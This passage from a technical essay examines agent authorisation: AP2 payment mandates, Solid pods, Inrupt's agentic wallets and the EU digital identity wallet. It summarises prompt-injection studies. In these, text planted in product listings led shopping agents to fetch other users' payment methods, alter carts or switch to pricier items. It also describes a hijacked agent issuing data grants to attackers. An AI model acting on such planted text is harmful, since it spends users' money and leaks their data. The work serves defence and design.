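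| Merchant's payment processor | Payment token, which may contain the Payment Mandate | The payment belongs to this cart |

The bank therefore doesn't need to see the shopping list. AP2 also requires selective disclosure, which means showing only some facts from a signed record. If the user had approved three merchants, the agent would reveal only the one it was buying from. But the parties can still share information under separate agreements, which AP2 doesn't cover.

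The agent sees more than any of them. It has the user's request, all the conditions, the offers, the cart and a description of the card such as "ending in 4242", though the protocol is meant to keep the full card number from it.

One weakness in these checks is that the merchant, who profits from the sale, is responsible for verifying that the cart contains only approved items. If a dishonest merchant skips this check, the credential provider may not notice, because it sees the amount but not the items. The signed records would expose the merchant in a dispute, but only after the user had paid.

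### Attacks on the choice before the signature

In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) tried to manipulate a shopping agent while it decided what to buy. They built the agent with the original version of AP2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had it look for outdoor basketball shoes. When they planted instructions in a product description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six the ranking clearly contradicted the user's wishes. In another test, they played a dishonest user who wanted other customers' data and got it in two of ten trials. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 51%. The mandates stayed cryptographically valid throughout.

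In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran a larger test on version 0.2, with an honest user and a malicious merchant who controlled the product text. They used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents specify by default. In 90% of attempts, the agent looked up another person's payment methods. In 56%, it built a cart that didn't match what the user had been shown.

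Their most interesting attack used no instructions. The merchant's text contained a single factual claim about stock or about how one product related to another, and in 73.3% of attempts the agent switched from the cheaper product on display to a more expensive one. The attack succeeded on all seventeen Google models, but it worked on one of the two models from other companies only 1.2% of the time. Human shoppers can be swayed the same way when a salesman tells them the cheaper product has sold out. Training a model to ignore planted instructions doesn't address this attack, because the text contains no instruction to ignore.

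Louck and colleagues also found two places where AP2's conditions had no effect. The agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists, so no mandate can limit the lookup. The sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the list of conditions empty, and AP2's software treats an empty list as having no violations.

Their defence, A-VIP, ties each lookup to the session that requested it and compares every line of the cart with the displayed listing. In their tests, these checks blocked the lookups of other people's payment methods and the mismatched carts, with no false alarms. A-VIP can't detect the misleading claim, because the more expensive product was on display at that price. Instead, it asks the user to confirm any spending that the original request didn't authorise. The same team designed the attacks and the defence, so these results would be more convincing if outsiders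 had tried to break A-VIP.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment, so they built a testbed and demonstrated all eight there. Manipulating the agent's context before anyone signs scored 7.2 out of 10, just above the high-risk threshold of 7. They also note that a user may approve a purchase from a marketplace while a hidden seller supplies the item.

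The survey by Mao and colleagues covers agentic commerce more widely and sorts threats into five groups:

- the integrity of the agent itself
- the authorisation of transactions
- trust between agents
- market manipulation
- compliance with regulations

It also describes twelve routes by which a failure in one layer of a system causes harm in another and bypasses that layer's defences. The attacks on AP2 fit this pattern because the merchant's text misleads the model and the resulting harm is a properly authorised payment. Mao and colleagues mark some of the twelve as more speculative because few published works demonstrate them directly.

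### What a valid mandate proves

If the trusted surface works correctly and signs with the user's key, a valid mandate proves that the user approved the terms and that nobody has changed them since. If it signs with the provider's key instead, the mandate proves that the agent's provider vouches for the approval. When the user is away, the agent's signature adds only proof that the agent chose this purchase. The other parties can compare the purchase with the user's limits.

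A mandate doesn't prove that the agent chose well or kept the user's data private. The trainers may be overpriced, and the agent may have passed over a better pair because of a sentence in a product description. The agent could also have told several merchants the user's budget and home address while shopping, and the mandates would look the same.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It says the conditions in a mandate limit the worst case.

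If the user's card has $5,000 of available credit, a hijacked agent that can charge it freely could spend all of it. With the sample mandate, the agent can make a payment of at most $200, within the hour, for one pair of trainers from one merchant. If another shop sells the same pair for $150, the user loses at most $50 and still gets the trainers. If the mandate limited only the amount, the agent could pay the attacker the full $200 and the user would get nothing in return.

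The $200 limit applies to each payment. If a hijacked agent signs three purchases under the same open mandate before any receipt comes back, and nobody rejects the duplicates, the loss could reach $600. AP2 makes ordinary code in the agent's software responsible for preventing this. Credential providers and card networks may reject duplicates, but they don't have to. Requiring them to do so would be safer, since they are outside the agent.

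*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a stricter design for cryptocurrency payments, in which a separate component holds the signing key and the spending rules. This component makes eight checks, including a limit per payment, a list of approved recipients, an overall budget and a review of the first payment to anyone new. It reads the recipient and amount from the transaction itself, so the agent can't misreport them. If a payment fails a check, the user has to approve it. Wang hypothesises that the design will block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or querying no more than 5% of legitimate ones, but leaves this to future tests. Wang warns that the guarantee does not hold if the agent can reach the signing function directly.

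Short-lived permissions protect money better than data. After an hour, the agent can no longer spend the $200, but it may still have a passport number it copied from the travel folder at 14:30.

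## Solid pods and Inrupt's wallets: personal data kept by the user and released by grant

The travel folder in the last example has to be on somebody's server. Most people's travel records are scattered across airlines, hotels and an email provider, and each company decides who can read its part. Solid is a set of web standards for keeping such records in a pod, a data store that the person controls. Apps request data from the pod instead of each keeping its own copy.

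Solid came out of research at MIT by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, and his colleagues. Their early program, the Tabulator, let people explore linked data in a browser. The group then wanted users to be able to change data as well as read it, so they needed access control. According to *A Short History of the Solid Protocol*, published by W3C, the web's standards body, project member Sandro Hawke came up with the name, short for "Social Linked Data". Mastercard funded two more years of work in the lab, and in 2017 Berners-Lee and John Bruce started a company, Inrupt, to sell Solid products. The Open Data Institute (2026), a British non-profit, now stewards Solid, and a W3C working group is preparing a formal standard that draws on Solid.

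A pod is storage space on a web server, and the pod's owner can choose which server. Each person, company or program that uses pods has a WebID, a web address that serves as its identity. When an app requests a file, software on the server checks the owner's rules and either returns the file or denies the request.

### One request from start to finish

Inrupt's main product is the Enterprise Solid Server, which releases data through access grants. An access grant is a signed record that allows a named party to read or write specified data until a set time. *Why We're Excited About Solid and MCP* (Ottenheimer, 2025), written by an Inrupt vice president, gives the example of a user who wants to share a driving licence with a car rental agency for 48 hours so that the agency can confirm the user's eligibility to rent.

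The agency's software first sends an access request that specifies the file, whether the software would read or change it, and, optionally, the reason. The server records the owner's decision as a signed grant with the status "approved" or "denied".

The agency collects the licence by sending an ordinary web request with an access token that identifies it. Inrupt's *Access Requests and Grants* calls the grant a receipt because the server looks it up and the agency doesn't have to exchange it for anything. Before version 3.0, dated 27 May in Inrupt's *3.0 Changelogs* (2026), the agency also needed a token from a separate service.

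A thief who copies the grant therefore gains nothing, whereas a basic macaroon works for anyone who holds it. The agency's access token is a more valuable target, because a thief could use it to collect any data customers have granted the agency.

The fields of a grant correspond closely to what the user wanted, with one exception.

| What the user wants | Field in the grant | What the server can compare it with |
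|---|---|---|
| Only the rental agency | The agency's WebID | The identity in the access token |
| Only the driving licence | The file's web address | The address in the request |
| Reading, not changing | Access mode | The type of request |
| For 48 hours | Expiry date | The clock |
| To confirm eligibility | Purpose (optional) | Nothing |

The purpose is a web address that stands for a reason such as "eligibility check". The server cannot verify the purpose, because the request looks the same whether the agency means to check the licence or to add the customer's home address to a marketing list. Recording it can still be useful, because the customer can point to the purpose the agency gave if it starts sending advertisements.

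A grant ends when it expires, when the owner revokes it, or when the person who gave it stops being an owner of the data. Inrupt's */issue Endpoint*, from the version 2.5 documentation, describes a revocation list in which each grant has its own position. Once the owner revokes a grant, the server can refuse the next request without re-encrypting data or replacing keys. The recipient still keeps any copies it has already made.

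In version 2.5, a grant without an expiry date lasts as long as the server's operator permits, or 365 days if the operator has set no maximum. A grant on a folder also covers everything inside it unless the request or grant specifies otherwise. If a user lets an AI agent read a "travel" folder in January and puts a passport scan in a subfolder in June, the agent could presumably read the scan, although nobody had decided whether it should. Short-lived grants for single files would avoid this, but the user would have to approve many more of them.

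Even a single file can reveal more than the recipient needs. A driving licence shows a home address, which the agency may not need to check that someone is allowed to drive. Inrupt's *ESS Version 2.7 Enhances Enterprise-Grade Sharing Controls* (2026) describes a feature called Data Views, which lets an owner release part of a structured record instead of all of it.

### Whoever runs the server can read the pod

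None of these steps gives the agency a decryption key. The server has the licence in readable form and decides whether to send a copy. Even if the operator encrypts its disks, the running server has to read the data to answer requests.

A pod's owner has to trust the operator to follow the access rules, keep intruders out and not look at the records. With attribute-based encryption, by contrast, a storage company can hold the records without being able to open them.

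According to the version 2.5 documentation, the operator's grant service signs each grant with its own key after the owner has logged in. The signature therefore proves only that the service recorded an approval, not that the owner gave one. Someone who took over the service could issue a grant that the owner had never seen. A signature from a key on the owner's phone would be stronger evidence of approval, but the owner would have another key that could be lost.

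A grant for the travel folder limits a hijacked agent much as the travel key does. The server will still hand over every file in that folder if the agent requests it, because the agent's identity and grant are both valid.

### An agent that can issue grants

In April 2025 Inrupt began promoting its wallets for use with AI. *Why Agentic Wallets™?* (Bruce, 2025) describes an "Agentic Wallet" that brings together public information, private records and transactions, and lets the user control which of these an AI system sees. To plan a week's meals, for example, an assistant could combine recipes from the web with the user's dietary restrictions and yesterday's grocery receipt.

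A month later, Ottenheimer described a prototype that connected these wallets to Anthropic's Claude through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to data sources and tools. He complained at the time that with MCP, users who wanted to show an agent one folder in Google Drive had to give it access to the whole drive. Solid's permissions could limit the agent to that folder.

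Besides letting Claude read data, the prototype let a user tell it to move last year's tax forms into the wallet, ask it who could see a receipt, or have it share the driving licence with the rental agency. To share the licence, Claude called the part of the server that issues access grants.

This convenience weakens the protection considerably. If an agent can issue grants without confirmation, instructions in a malicious email could make it grant an attacker a year's access to the tax folder. The attacker could then collect the files directly from the server, even after the user switches the agent off. Ottenheimer doesn't mention a confirmation step outside the model, but Inrupt's server allows one, because an operator can restrict which applications may issue grants. The agent could prepare a grant, and a separate app that runs no language model could show it to the user for approval,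 much as AP2's trusted surface does for payments.

Agent access has since become part of the product. ESS version 3.0 includes an MCP server, which Devendran (*ESS Version 3.0*, 2026) presents as a way for companies to give AI assistants access to customers' data. Inrupt's *Release Notes* (2026) list a bug-fix release, 3.5.1, dated 12 October.

Bruce Schneier, the best-known security expert to support this approach, is also Inrupt's Chief of Security Architecture, as he states at the start of *Data Wallets Using the Solid Protocol* (2024). There he argues that a wallet needs an open standard, detailed permissions and strong security, and that Solid supplies them. In *Privacy for Agentic AI* (May 2025), he reported early demonstrations of the agentic wallet and a test environment being built inside Visa, and warned that making the wallet work would take an extraordinary amount of trust. His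 arguments may be right, but he is arguing for his own company's product, so they can't replace an outside review.

Ordinary pods have been used more than agentic ones. When Inrupt announced version 2.0, it said the Flemish government's digital agency relied on access grants in services for citizens. The company expected version 2.0 to serve millions of users. The BBC ran a smaller trial in which people collected their viewing and listening histories in pods to get better recommendations.

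### Charlie, and data that is deliberately wrong

In June 2026 Inrupt presented Charlie, a planned assistant that would sit between a user's data vault and a language model such as ChatGPT. According to Inrupt's *Charlie Makes an Appearance* (2026), when the user asks a question, Charlie would pick out the relevant data in the vault, remove anything that identifies the user, and then alter the remaining details so that they are close to the truth but not exact. Bruce's *Charlie* (2026) adds that the user has to consent before anything leaves the vault.

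Suppose someone who earns $48,250 asks how much to save each month. Charlie might leave out the person's name and employer and give the income as $49,100. The advice would hardly change, and the AI company would learn less accurate information about the person. Inrupt's *The feature that makes Charlie "the most interesting thing in tech"* (2026) quotes Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, who was delighted by the idea of feeding false data to a language model.

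The method works when a rough answer is enough. If a housing subsidy stops at $49,000, the altered income would produce the wrong answer. An airline needs the passenger's real name. An agent that acts for people often needs exact data, so blurring can't replace limits on who gets that data.

Inrupt hasn't explained how it chooses the false values, which affects how well they protect the user. If Charlie added a new random error of up to $5,000 to the user's income each time, anyone who could link 100 of the user's questions could average the incomes and would usually come within a few hundred dollars of the true one. Charlie could prevent this by always giving the same false income, such as $49,100, but a fixed combination of false values would help a company recognise the same person in different conversations.

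Nobody outside Inrupt appears to have published a test of the blurring, and Inrupt has given no figures for how often a model could still identify a user. Bruce writes that Bob Hedges, an adviser to Inrupt and former chief data officer of Visa, helped to "pressure-test" Charlie against the problems banks face, but Bruce reports no results. Outsiders can't yet try Charlie, since Inrupt's *Meet Charlie* describes a product still to be released through partner companies and governments.

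Charlie would also need broad access to do its job. In Japan Today's *World Wide Web pioneer calls for AI to preserve 'original values'*, Berners-Lee told the news agency AFP that Charlie looks at the question and decides which information to send. If a language model makes that decision, a cleverly worded document in the vault could influence it. The consent screen is then an important safeguard, but a weak one if it appears before every question.

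A bank, a government or a telecommunications company would host the vault, and Inrupt says it can't see the data. Bruce says Charlie works for both the bank and the customer. Their interests mostly coincide when the worry is that an AI company will build a profile of the customer, but less so when the customer asks whether to move a mortgage to a competitor. The bank runs the server that stores both that question and the customer's finances.

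### From access rules to rules on use

Once the rental agency has the licence, the pod cannot control how the agency uses it. *A Blockchain-driven Architecture for Usage Control in Solid* (Basile, Di Ciccio and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a basic limitation of Solid and proposes keeping the recipient's copy inside protected hardware that enforces the owner's conditions. Other researchers have tried to make the conditions clearer, without special hardware.

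Solid's two existing rule languages mostly express who may do what to which document. The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL), a W3C standard, can also express prohibitions and duties, such as "delete after 24 hours". Slabbinck, Termont and colleagues built a prototype that replaces Solid's rules with ODRL policies and moves the access decision to a separate authorisation server (*From Access Control to Usage Control with User-Managed Access*, 2026).

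In this design, the pod refuses the agency's first request and sends back a ticket. The agency takes the ticket and proof of its identity to the authorisation server, which checks them against the owner's policies and the current time. If at least one permission applies and no prohibition does, the agency gets a token to show the pod. If no rule applies, it gets no token. Because the two servers are separate, the company storing the files no longer has to make the access decisions, and one set of policies could cover pods with several companies. The exchange uses the User-Managed Access protocol, whereas Inrupt removed its own User-Managed Access exchange in version 3.0.

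The prototype also ignores folder structure when it evaluates policies. Slabbinck and colleagues note that this might prevent leaks when an owner has forgotten a permissive rule on a parent folder. The passport scan in the travel subfolder would have stayed private until somebody wrote a rule for it.

However, much of what ODRL can express has no effect yet. The prototype verifies who is asking but not for what purpose, which the paper leaves to future work. Even when the prototype can process a stated purpose, the agency will be stating its own. If the agency has to sign that statement, a customer could later prove that it lied, but the agency would still get the licence.

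The agency also may not know that it has a duty to delete the file after 24 hours, because it receives only a token and never sees the policy. It has no way to report the deletion either. Slabbinck and colleagues suggest putting a policy inside the token and adding a channel for proof of deletion, but it is hard to see what would prove that no other copy exists.

*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) finds a similar gap in EDC, software that companies use to exchange data under negotiated agreements. EDC checks tokens and can stop a transfer, but it has no component that anonymises data when an agreement requires it. The paper also notes that ODRL can't restrict how a recipient passes on its permission. An agent that hands part of a job to a helper agent would need such a restriction, which macaroons can express in one extra line.

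### Trust Envelopes

A policy can at least accompany the data. *Incentivizing Sustainable Data Exchanges through Unique Contextualization of History and Destiny*, by Slabbinck, Esteves and colleagues, proposes a "Trust Envelope", a signed and dated document that ties one piece of data to its origin and to what one recipient may do with it.

In one example, a shop that sells wine must check that buyers are over 18. The buyer doesn't want to end up in a loyalty programme, and the shop wants to prove later that it checked. An envelope could contain the buyer's age, state that the information came from a scanned driving licence, and permit its use for this purchase only, and the shop could show the envelope in an audit.

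The shop can still throw the envelope away and keep the age, so the proposal relies on incentives. It divides businesses into those that already obey data protection law, those that would like to but find it expensive, and those that mean to break it. Trust Envelopes are for the second group, because they make lawful use cheaper to prove. The paper leaves deliberate offenders to the courts.

That division is sensible for companies, but an AI agent complicates it. A shop may intend to obey the law, but if a malicious customer hijacks its agent, the agent can still misuse the data. The envelope would help the shop work out afterwards what its agent should have done. Preventing the misuse would require other software that reads the policy and can stop the agent.

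### Releasing less detail: Puda

If a recipient's use is so hard to control, it makes sense to send less in the first place. Puda, from researchers at SoftBank and several smaller Japanese organisations, lets users choose how much detail an outside agent gets. Maeda, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *Puda*, describe a browser extension that records the pages a person visits and software that turns the record into three versions:

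- a detailed history, with addresses, titles and summaries of pages
- keywords taken from those pages
- categories from a fixed list, such as a type of music or sport

The categories offer the strongest protection. A language model picks them, but it can choose only from a list, so it can't disclose a hospital's name or a street. The list has 810 entries at its most detailed level. A category can still be revealing if it is the name of a disease.

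To test how much this lowers the quality of an agent's suggestions, eight people browsed the web as 20 fictional characters, making 50 to 110 page visits for each. A travel-planning agent then suggested trips, and a language model scored them from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the character's tastes, how fresh they were and how well the agent justified them.

| Data the travel agent received | Average score |
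|---|---|
| None | 2.28 |
| Profile only | 3.30 |
| Profile and detailed categories | 4.20 |
| Profile and best set of keywords | 4.27 |
| Profile and full history | 4.32 |

The paper's headline figure is that categories achieve 97.2% of the full history's score (4.20 against 4.32). This makes the result look a little better than it is, because the profile alone achieves 76%. The categories deliver about 88% of the improvement that the full history brings over the profile, which is still a very good result while withholding every page the person visited.

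A bigger reservation is that the agent received the user's profile (name, address, gender, age and date of birth) in every condition except "none". Maeda and colleagues reason that people give such details when they open an account anyway. But the experiment doesn't show how well categories work for an agent without the profile, and a hijacked travel agent could have leaked the home address in every condition that included it.

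The scores are also uncertain, because the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, planned the trips and judged them, and its judgements agreed only moderately with those of eight human raters (correlations of about 0.5). Travel suggestions are also an easy case for vague data, because an agent can make them without exact details, whereas it needs the actual record to find last month's hotel booking.

Maeda and colleagues designed Puda's authorisation step, which would limit each agent to the level the user chose, but did not build it. They also produced the categories with GPT-5 nano in OpenAI's cloud, because the small models that run on a user's own device couldn't handle so much text. The experiment therefore kept the detailed history from the travel agent but sent it to OpenAI. Better small models should remove the need for this, and may already have done so.

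### The case against pods

Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues argue in *Data Portability Revisited* (2025, reposted October 2026), a law review article, that pods improve on today's consent forms but serve companies more than people. They object that data in a pod is accessible by default rather than private, that people will end up with many pods and therefore more copies of their data, and that large companies will set the standards. They prefer a "user-held" model, in which each person gathers data from every service into one private environment and apps run there. Paulius Jurcys, one of the four authors, co-founded Prifina, a company building such a system.

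The claim about defaults is the weakest of these, because in Inrupt's documented process a requester gets nothing until the owner approves. The article bases its claim on a piece about Solid that mentions cases where certain organisations must have access for legal compliance. Those cases are a fair reason for concern, but they don't make pods open to everyone. The year-long grants and the inclusion of subfolders would have been better evidence that the defaults favour access.

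They have a stronger point about the number of pods. If a bank, a broadcaster and a government each give a customer a pod, the customer must trust three operators and keep track of three sets of permissions. Defenders can answer that separate pods also limit the damage when one fails. A single environment with someone's location history, purchases and heart rate would be very convenient for an AI agent, but it would also be useful to anyone who hijacked the agent.

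Inrupt designs for companies. Its customers are banks and governments, and it advertises Charlie to banks as a new channel to consumers. Solid itself is more open. The ODRL prototype from Ghent uses the open-source Community Solid Server, and someone with the skill and patience can run a pod at home. Few people will, so for most users the choice of operator will depend on which organisations offer pods and how easy it is to move between them.

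Bringing apps to the data would be a real gain, because a company that never receives a copy can't misuse it. This could also be done with pods. Spadea, Carta and Dasgupta (2026) propose language-model agents that run locally and work directly on the pod. When an outside app does need the data, the user-held model has the same gap as Solid, because the app asks, gives a reason, and gets a copy if the user agrees.

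## The European Digital Identity Wallet: proving one fact without handing over the document

The car rental agency that collected a driving licence from a customer's pod also got the customer's home address. With the European Digital Identity Wallet, a phone app that holds signed digital documents, the customer could prove to the agency that they are allowed to drive without revealing their address. The agency can check the issuer's signature on that one fact, so it doesn't have to rely on a claim by the customer or an AI agent.

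### What the law requires

*Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires every member state to provide at least one wallet, free of charge to individuals. A government can run the wallet itself, appoint a company to do so, or recognise a private wallet. Using a wallet is voluntary, and nobody may lose access to a service or a job for declining. An accredited body must certify each wallet. If a security breach makes a wallet unreliable, the state must suspend it, and withdraw it if nobody has fixed the problem within three months.

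The company or agency that provides the wallet may not collect more information about how the wallet is used than the service needs. It also may not combine wallet data with data from its other services unless the user asks it to. The wallet must keep a log of what it sent to whom. Through the log, the user can ask a recipient to erase data and can report a suspicious request to the data protection authority.

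An organisation that wants data from wallets must register in the member state where it is established and list the data it will request. It may not ask for anything else. It must identify itself to the user, and it must accept a pseudonym from the user unless the law requires the user's real identity.

Public bodies that require electronic identification online must accept the wallets. Banks, telecommunications companies and other private services required to use strong authentication must accept them too, though small firms are exempt. The private services have until 24 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *European Digital Identity Wallets* (2026).

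### Wallets available in December 2026

Member states have until 24 December 2026 to provide a wallet. The regulation gave them two years from the day its detailed rules took effect, and the first of those rules did so on 24 December 2024, according to RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from Estonia's information system authority. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2979* (2024), which covers the wallets' core functions, dates from 28 November 2024, a week after the Commission's own deadline under the regulation. As of 5 December 2026, the deadline for wallets had not passed, but some countries will clearly miss it.

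Espansione TV's *IT-Wallet su IO, il portafoglio digitale è disponibile per tutti* (2026) reports that Italy opened its IT-Wallet to all citizens and residents on 4 December. Anyone with an electronic identity card can add a driving licence, a health card, proof of residence and academic qualifications. In late November, Biometric Update's *Italy opens digital ID wallet to public with legally valid driving licenses* listed Denmark's AltID and France's wallet as the only others in use.

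Romania plans a limited beta on 22 December, which it intends to count as meeting the deadline, and a public launch on 14 January (Biometric Update, *Romania sets January 14 launch for national EUDI Wallet*). Germany is aiming for 2 January, nine days after the deadline. Its first version will lack pseudonymous logins and qualified electronic signatures, although the regulation requires both (Biometric Update, *Germany’s EUDI Wallet push highlights Europe’s implementation gap*). Sweden does not expect to have a wallet before 2028 (Biometric Update, *EUDI Wallet deadline nears as Europe’s rollout picture remains uneven*).

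None of the wallets in use appears to have the required certificate. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallets on track for uneven launch and hesitant relying parties* reports that the Commission's public register listed no certified national wallet in mid-November, and that an executive at the identity company Signicat thought meeting the formal requirements might take until late 2027. An Italian can already show a digital driving licence to the police, but a shop in another country has less reason to trust it than the law was meant to provide.

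### A signed list of hashes

An ordinary signature covers a whole document, so blacking out the birth date invalidates it. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) defines the SD-JWT format, which avoids this problem by having the issuer sign a list of hashes instead of the facts themselves. SD-JWT is one of the formats European wallets use.

Suppose Giulia Rossi wants to prove that she is Italian without revealing her birth date. In a toy version, the issuer gives each fact a number, adds a random number called a salt, squares the sum, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101.

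| Fact | Number | Salt | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family name: Rossi | 44 | 12 | 56² = 3,136 | 5 |
| Birth date: 14 March 2001 | 27 | 58 | 85² = 7,225 | 54 |
| Nationality: Italian | 9 | 31 | 40² = 1,600 | 85 |

1. The issuer shuffles the hashes into the list "54, 85, 5", adds an expiry date and the public key of Giulia's wallet, and signs the result. It sends the wallet this signed list together with all three facts and their salts.
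2. A website asks for Giulia's nationality. Her wallet sends the signed list and one line: "nationality, Italian, 31".
3. The wallet also signs a short message with its private key. The message contains the website's name, the time, a fresh random number from the website and a hash of everything the wallet is sending.
4. The website checks both signatures. It then adds 9 and 31, squares the sum, gets a remainder of 85 and finds 85 on the list.

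The website also sees 54 and 5, but can't tell what they stand for, or even that one of them represents a birth date. Giulia can't claim to be French, because the hash of "French" isn't on the list. With this toy hash, she could find a salt that made "French" match a number on the list, but she couldn't do that with a real hash such as SHA-256.

The salt keeps the website from guessing. Without it, the website could hash all 36,500 or so dates in the past hundred years in a fraction of a second and see which result was on the list. Real salts should have at least 128 random bits, which makes for far too many possible values to try.

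The wallet's own signature in step 3 ties the proof to one website and one occasion. Like the signed requests that protect a macaroon, it makes a stolen copy useless without the private key. SD-JWT makes this signature optional, so a website must decide in advance whether to require it. If the website checked the signature only when one was present, a thief could leave it out.

The issuer decides which facts can be disclosed separately. If the issuer hashes the whole address as one fact, Giulia can't show her town without her street. The list can also reveal that a fact has been withheld. Fett and colleagues give the example of a man with two nationalities who shows only one. The website can see that there is a second entry under "nationalities", but not which country it is. The issuer can hide the number of nationalities by adding decoy hashes.

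### How one signature links two visits

Giulia uses the same credential to show a wine shop that she is over 18 and to show a pharmacy her name. Each learns one fact, but both also receive the same hashes, the same public key and the same issuer's signature, a long number that is different for every credential. If the two compare records, they can use these values to find the wine shop customer's name. Anyone else can do the same if a thief steals both databases and publishes them.

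Fett and colleagues describe a partial remedy called batch issuance. The issuer gives the wallet a batch of, say, 30 credentials with the same facts but different salts, keys and signatures, and the wallet uses a new one for each website. The issuer also has to round or randomise their timestamps, because an unusual issue time would link the credentials.

The issuer can still recognise every credential in the batch, because it made them. If it keeps a record of them and the wine shop passes on the signature, the issuer learns where Giulia buys wine. No format based on salted hashes, including the one used for mobile driving licences, can prevent this. Many issuers will be governments, which could order shops to report the signatures.

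The regulation requires a technical framework that prevents issuers or anyone else from obtaining data for tracking users, unless the user has explicitly authorised it. The SD-JWT format doesn't provide all of this protection, so part of it has to come from rules about what shops may store and share. According to Biometric Update, a study for Germany's national consumer federation found that organisations could link a person's activity across services by pooling signed credentials.

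### Proofs that look different every time

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. According to the regulation's preamble, which isn't binding, member states should build such methods into the wallets.

In a small example, Giulia wants to prove that she knows a secret number, 7, without revealing it. Her public number is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ = 128 is divided by 23.

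- She picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
- The shop replies with a random challenge, 3.
- She multiplies the challenge by her secret and adds her random number: 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps in this arithmetic, so she divides by 11 and sends the remainder, 3.
- The shop calculates 2³ = 8. It also calculates 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which leaves 8 when divided by 23. The two match.

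Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare a valid answer to only one of the 11 possible challenges in advance, and the shop could choose any of them. Giulia's answer reveals nothing about her secret, because a secret of 5 and a random number of 10 would also have produced a 3. Real systems use numbers too large for the shop to work back from the 13 to the secret. The next time Giulia proves the same thing, she picks another random number and the messages look different.

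BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Dan Boneh, Xavier Boyen and Hovav Shacham, apply this idea to a signed credential. The issuer signs all the facts together with one signature. Each time Giulia shows one of them, her wallet disguises the signature with fresh random numbers. It then proves, much as in the example, that it holds the hidden facts and a genuine signature covering both them and the revealed fact. The shop checks the proof against the issuer's public key with a pairing, the operation that identity-based encryption uses.

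The shop never sees the original signature, so it has nothing it could match with the pharmacy's records or send to the issuer. This doesn't help if the revealed facts identify Giulia anyway, as her full name probably would.

Because BBS relies on pairings, a large quantum computer could calculate an issuer's private key and forge credentials. But it couldn't uncover the facts hidden in old proofs, because the random numbers hide them completely. BBS therefore protects better than pairing-based encryption against an attacker who stores data now to break later. A more immediate obstacle is that phone security chips, which should hold the wallet's private key, generally support ordinary signatures but not BBS.

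### A birth date and "over 18"

In a country of 60 million people, about 2,000 share any given date of birth. A date of birth combined with a postcode that covers 15,000 people will often identify one person. Most of the population is over 18, so revealing that fact does little to identify anyone.

With salted hashes, the wallet can reveal or hide a birth date but can't calculate anything from it, so the issuer has to include "over 18" as a separate fact. If a rental agency requires drivers to be 25 and the issuer didn't include a fact for that age, the customer has to show the full birth date.

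A zero-knowledge proof can work from the birth date itself. On 5 December 2026, an adult is anyone born on or before 5 December 2008. Giulia was born 2,823 days before that cut-off. Her wallet proves that this difference fits into 16 binary digits without revealing it. For someone born after the cut-off, the difference would be negative, which in the proof's arithmetic becomes a number too large to fit. The agency can ask about 25 or any other age, and the issuer only needs to provide a signed birth date in a suitable format.

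| What the wallet sends | What the shop learns about age | Can two shops match their records? |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date, with its salt | The exact date | Yes, and a new credential for each shop helps only a little, because the date itself is a clue |
| "Over 18: yes", with its salt | Over 18 | Yes, unless the wallet uses a new credential for each shop |
| Zero-knowledge proof from the birth date | Over 18 | Not from the proof |

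### An agent that never holds the document

Suppose Giulia asks an AI agent to order wine. If she gives it a scan of her driving licence for the age check, a hijacked agent can pass the scan on.

With the wallet, the agent fills the basket and the shop asks for proof of age. Giulia's phone shows her the request, and she approves it with her fingerprint. The wallet sends the proof straight to the shop, and the agent learns only that the check succeeded. It can't leak her birth date or licence number, whatever instructions it has read, because it never had them. This is a stronger guarantee than an access grant for the licence, and it gives the shop better evidence than a scan.

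The protection depends on where the credential and its private key are kept. Fett and colleagues use "holder" to mean the user, the user's software or both, and they leave consent to whoever builds the system. An AI agent could therefore hold a credential in this format, along with its key, and decide for itself what to reveal, which would remove most of the protection.

European law makes it doubtful that an AI agent could operate a wallet on its own. The European Union requires that wallets share data "under the sole control of the user", and defines a user as a person or an organisation, or a person who represents one, so software doesn't qualify. The European Commission's implementing regulation, as adopted in 2024, also requires a wallet to authenticate its user before doing anything else.

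The articles on wallets contain no rule about AI agents. Giulia might want to tell her wallet to prove that she is over 18 to any registered wine shop without asking her each time. One could argue that she is still in control, since she wrote the rule and can cancel it, or that she no longer controls each disclosure. The convenience is probably worth it for "over 18" but not for a name and address. A fixed program in the wallet, not the agent, should apply any such rule.

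### Too many questions, and too many approvals

A wine shop might register to request a name, an address and a birth date when it only needs to know that the buyer is over 18. The regulation's preamble says registration should not involve approval in advance, so an excessive request may go unchallenged until somebody complains. Giulia can refuse to share the extra data, but if the shop won't sell to her otherwise, she may well agree.

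Requests may also become more common because they are easy to make. Mediafax's *Portofelul digital al UE ajunge pe telefoanele europenilor* describes a concern about "over-identification", in which organisations start asking for official identity where they never did before. In Antena 3's *Actele tale, într-o singură aplicație*, Thomas Lohninger, who runs the digital rights group epicenter.works, says a student asked for a student card should be able to share the name of the university and perhaps the subject, but not the student number, or to share nothing.

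Users may also approve wallet requests out of habit. Claude Code's users accepted nearly every permission prompt, and a fingerprint takes no more thought than a click. If Giulia's agent causes ten wallet requests a week and one in 500 is bad, she will see about one bad request a year, after hundreds of good ones, and she probably won't notice it.

The wallet could handle some of these cases without her. Member states must publish the register of requesters in a signed form that software can read, so a wallet could compare each request with the register and refuse to share any data the shop hadn't listed. This wouldn't stop a shop that had registered to ask for more data than it needs.

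### A hijacked agent and a valid proof

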